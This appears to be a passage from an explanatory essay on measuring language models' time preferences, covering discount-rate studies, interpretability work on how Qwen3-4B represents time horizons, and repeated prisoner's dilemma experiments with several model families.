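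Qwen3-8B behaved this way, though its curve changed when the researchers switched its reasoning on or off. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B did the reverse, needing a smaller premium for a longer wait. Most of the other models, from the Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families, showed no orderly trade-off either. In the same study, Qwen3-4B chose between gambles almost exactly according to their average payoff, so its problem wasn't a general inability to compare sums.

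A k of 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B therefore seems to summarize 27 answers rather than measure a stable property of the model. If a model doesn't trade money against delay consistently, no value of k or γ will predict its choices for new sums and delays.

The wording of the prompt also affects a model's choices. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's "manipulability" as the change in its choices between a prompt that stresses the future and one that stresses the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options when the prompt stressed the future, but adapted only partly to the identity and location of the person they were choosing for. Sensitivity to the prompt is useful in an assistant, which should be able to plan for both patient and impatient clients, but it means that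 a measured discount rate describes a model only under the prompt used.

### Why money is a poor measure of patience

Even an orderly discount curve might not reflect a language model's time preferences. Suppose someone can choose between $1,000 now and $1,060 in a year, and can borrow at 5% a year. They should take the later payment however impatient they are, because they can borrow $1,000 today, spend it, repay $1,050 next year and keep $10. Their choice of payment depends on the interest rate, and their discount factor γ affects only when they spend the money.

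Over a one-year delay, a k of about 0.00014 corresponds to an interest rate of 5%, the 0.0016 for Claude and Gemini to 58%, and the 0.013 for people to about 475%. The models' answers are therefore closer than people's to what a financial adviser would recommend. The models may be better at the arithmetic, or at reproducing such advice, without being more patient.

Qwen's written reasoning suggests that its choices were based on recalled advice. The smaller model repeatedly mentioned "liquidity" and "opportunity cost", even where they made no sense. The larger model, playing a heroin patient, sometimes chose to wait because waiting would help with recovery. It even chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today, as practice in impulse control. Real heroin patients are less willing to wait than other people, so the model was probably drawing on what people write about recovery.

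An agent's discount curve for money is also steeper than its discount curve for utility if each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. For example, if an agent's utility is the square root of the amount of money it receives, and it values $2,000 in two years as highly as $1,000 now, it gives money two years away a weight of 0.5 but utility two years away a weight of 0.71.

Finally, the model never receives the money or waits for it. Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence that a model's stated preferences are consistent with its other answers. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest in just over 60% of cases. But both measures are answers to questions, so they provide little evidence of what a model would give up during a task to gain something later.

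### How a model represents a time horizon

Looking inside a model could show whether it has any general way of handling time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the smaller Qwen model. They copied internal activity from a run with one time horizon into a run with another and checked whether the model's choice changed. The parts that most affected the choice were in the upper half of the model's 36 layers, especially layer 24.

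Time horizons from seconds to centuries were arranged in order of length in the model's internal activity. Just after the model read the question, this activity reflected the horizon but not yet the choice. Over the next few tokens, the model's attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, turned the horizon into a preference for the sooner or the later option.

The researchers could also shift this preference in either direction. By adding a fixed pattern to the activity in layer 22, they multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. A slightly stronger push made the model's writing worse. They call the evidence for this control suggestive. The same layers also carry unrelated information, such as how reliable a chain of reasoning has been so far, so they aren't dedicated to this preference.

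A model can represent a horizon without acting on it. In another test, the researchers offered the Qwen model $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years, and told it when the results would count, which sets a hard cutoff. With a cutoff one to five years away, the ten-year payment is worth nothing, but the model chose it about half the time. With a two-year cutoff, its answer changed every time the researchers swapped the order of the options.

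Of the 30 models tested, the stronger ones did much better. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3 chose the payment that would arrive in time in 95% to 100% of cases, though the smaller Claude models seemed to follow a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. These results show that capable models can apply a cutoff that someone gives them, but not whether the models' own goals have one.

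### When cooperation is worth it

Repeated games avoid some of the problems with money, because points earn no interest and each choice can affect what happens next. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting always earns more in a single round, so a player who cares only about its own points has a reason to cooperate only if doing so affects later rounds.

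Let w be the weight of the next round relative to the present one. If the game ends after each round with probability p and the player has discount factor γ, then w = γ(1−p). Suppose the other player cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout is worth

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1−w),

while defecting from now on is worth

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1−w).

After multiplying both by 1−w, cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 0.5. Sustaining cooperation with a more forgiving partner requires more patience. Against tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, a player can defect once and then cooperate to get its partner to cooperate again. It gets 5 and 0 over two rounds instead of 3 and 3, so cooperating throughout is at least as good only if 3 + 3w ≥ 5, which means w must be at least 2/3.

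High patience makes lasting cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, defecting is the best reply at any w.

When both players know which round is last, backward induction rules out cooperation. In round 10 of 10, there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 9 can change that, so they defect in round 9 as well, and so on back to the start. This happens even at γ = 1. It also happens if the game ends at random but both players know it can't go beyond round 15, because round 15, if reached, would be the last.

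A sliding window has a different effect from a known last round. Suppose a player counts only this round and the next in an endless game against the partner who never forgives. Cooperating now and defecting in the next round is worth 3 + 5 = 8, while defecting now is worth 5 + 1 = 6, so the player cooperates and plans to defect next time. When the next round comes, the window has moved and the comparison is the same, so the player cooperates again and never carries out the planned defection.

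### Changing the chance that the game ends

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested language models with these payoffs. They ran tournaments of 24 players, with two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten traditional strategies such as tit for tat. After each of five phases, the more successful players gained copies and the less successful ones lost them. The researchers prompted each model with the payoffs, the chance of the match ending after each round and the history so far, and told it to maximize its total score.

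The table compares the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini with the expected scores of a player that doesn't discount, facing the partner who never forgives:

| Chance of ending | Score for cooperating | Score for defecting | Gemini cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's behaviour changed as the theory suggests. When each round has a 75% chance of being the last, w is at most 0.25, so defecting is better however patient the player is. GPT-4o mini cooperated more when it had the least to gain from cooperating, and it had disappeared from that tournament by the third phase.

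The models' written explanations fit this difference. In a sample from the 75% tournament, Gemini mentioned the horizon in 146 of 148 explanations and GPT-4o mini in 3 of 10. In one of those three, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance that the match would end, then decided to cooperate because this might build trust. At a 25% chance of ending, Gemini cooperated 63% of the time when it mentioned the horizon and 82% when it didn't. This is only a correlation, since Gemini may have mentioned the horizon to justify a choice it was already inclined to make.

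Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, with small models that are now old. The models' opponents also changed as the population evolved, so the chance of a match ending wasn't the only difference between conditions. This is unlikely to explain a drop as large as Gemini's to 2%, but it might explain Gemini's smaller drop from 85% to 77%.

The experiment reveals little about the discount factor, γ. If a player cooperates at a 25% chance of ending for the sake of future payoffs, its γ must be at least 0.67, while defecting at 75% is consistent with any γ. To estimate γ, researchers would have to raise the chance of ending gradually until the model stops cooperating. If it stopped at 40% against the partner who never forgives, its γ would be 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. That γ would apply to a goal given in the prompt, and could differ from the γ for any goal the model acquired in training.

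### Random endings and fixed lengths

A long game and an uncertain ending could both encourage cooperation. To separate them, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated an earlier experiment with people, using six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Some games continued after each round with a fixed probability, while others had a known length equal to the average length of the random ones. The human players had cooperated at these rates:

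| Average length | Random ending | Known length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 9% | 10% |
| 2 rounds | 27% | 10% |
| 4 rounds | 38% | 21% |

In this version, each player got 65 if both cooperated and 35 if both defected, and a lone defector got 100. By the same calculation as before, w has to be at least 35/65, or about 0.54, for cooperation to be worthwhile. The games that lasted two rounds on average had a continuation probability of 0.5, just below that threshold, but people still cooperated more in them than in games of exactly two rounds. The models also cooperated more when further rounds were possible, but Zheng and colleagues found that they adjusted less than people did.

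Interpreting such results requires knowing what the players were told about when the game would end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports a game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in which models cooperated 89% to 95% of the time through round 15. The prompts didn't tell the models about any maximum length, so cooperating was a reasonable choice for a patient player and not a failure of backward induction. An earlier version of the paper had described the players as knowing the maximum length, in which case the theory predicts defection from the start.

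### Cooperation in the last round

Knowing the length affects some models a great deal and others hardly at all. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, told 25 models exactly how many rounds they would play. In ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, the models differed most in the last round:

| Player | Behaviour before the last round | Cooperation in round 10 |
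|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% in round 1, above 54% through round 9 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Almost always cooperates in round 1 | 57% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 3% in every round | Below 3% |
| People in earlier studies | Declines over the game | 10–20% |

Gemini 3 Pro's sudden change is the clearest sign in these experiments that a known cutoff affects a model's choices. Waiting until the last round to defect was the best plan against tit for tat, earning 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout and 14 for defecting throughout. Backward induction predicts defection from round 1, but that prediction assumes an opponent who reasons in the same way. Gemini 3 Pro played only against fixed strategies, so its earlier cooperation doesn't show that its backward induction was incomplete.

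GPT-5 Nano's behaviour is harder to interpret, because two ways of reasoning both lead to defection in every round. It might have worked backwards from round 10, or it might have treated every round as a separate game, as a player with γ = 0 would.

The fall in Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation from nearly 100% to 57% in round 10 may have nothing to do with the deadline. Across all rounds, Claude cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 5% of the time after its opponent defected. Some of the fixed strategies it played against always defect. If about 59% of its opponents cooperated in round 9 and Claude responded at its usual rates, it would cooperate 57% of the time in round 10.

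Patience also cannot explain why Claude cooperates in the last round, because no later round remains to reward it. Returning cooperation for cooperation fits Claude's choices better than valuing the other player's points as well as its own. If Claude gave those points a weight a, cooperating with a cooperator would be worth 3 + 3a and defecting would be worth 5, so it would cooperate whenever a is at least 2/3, even at γ = 0. But a player with that weight would also cooperate with a defector, since 5a would be more than 1 + a, and Claude rarely does this. Affonso notes that Claude mentions fairness and mutual benefit in its reasoning even in round 10, but cannot rule out that it simply doesn't apply backward induction.

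The evidence for individual frontier models is thin, because each combination of model, game and opponent was tested only once. Results also vary between set-ups. GPT-4o mini cooperated about 50% of the time in Affonso's games, but 87% to 96% of the time in the tournaments with random endings. A model's cooperation rate depends on its patience, its concern for the other player, its expectations about that player and its reading of the rules. How much its behaviour changes when only the ending is different is therefore better evidence of its horizon than its overall cooperation rate.
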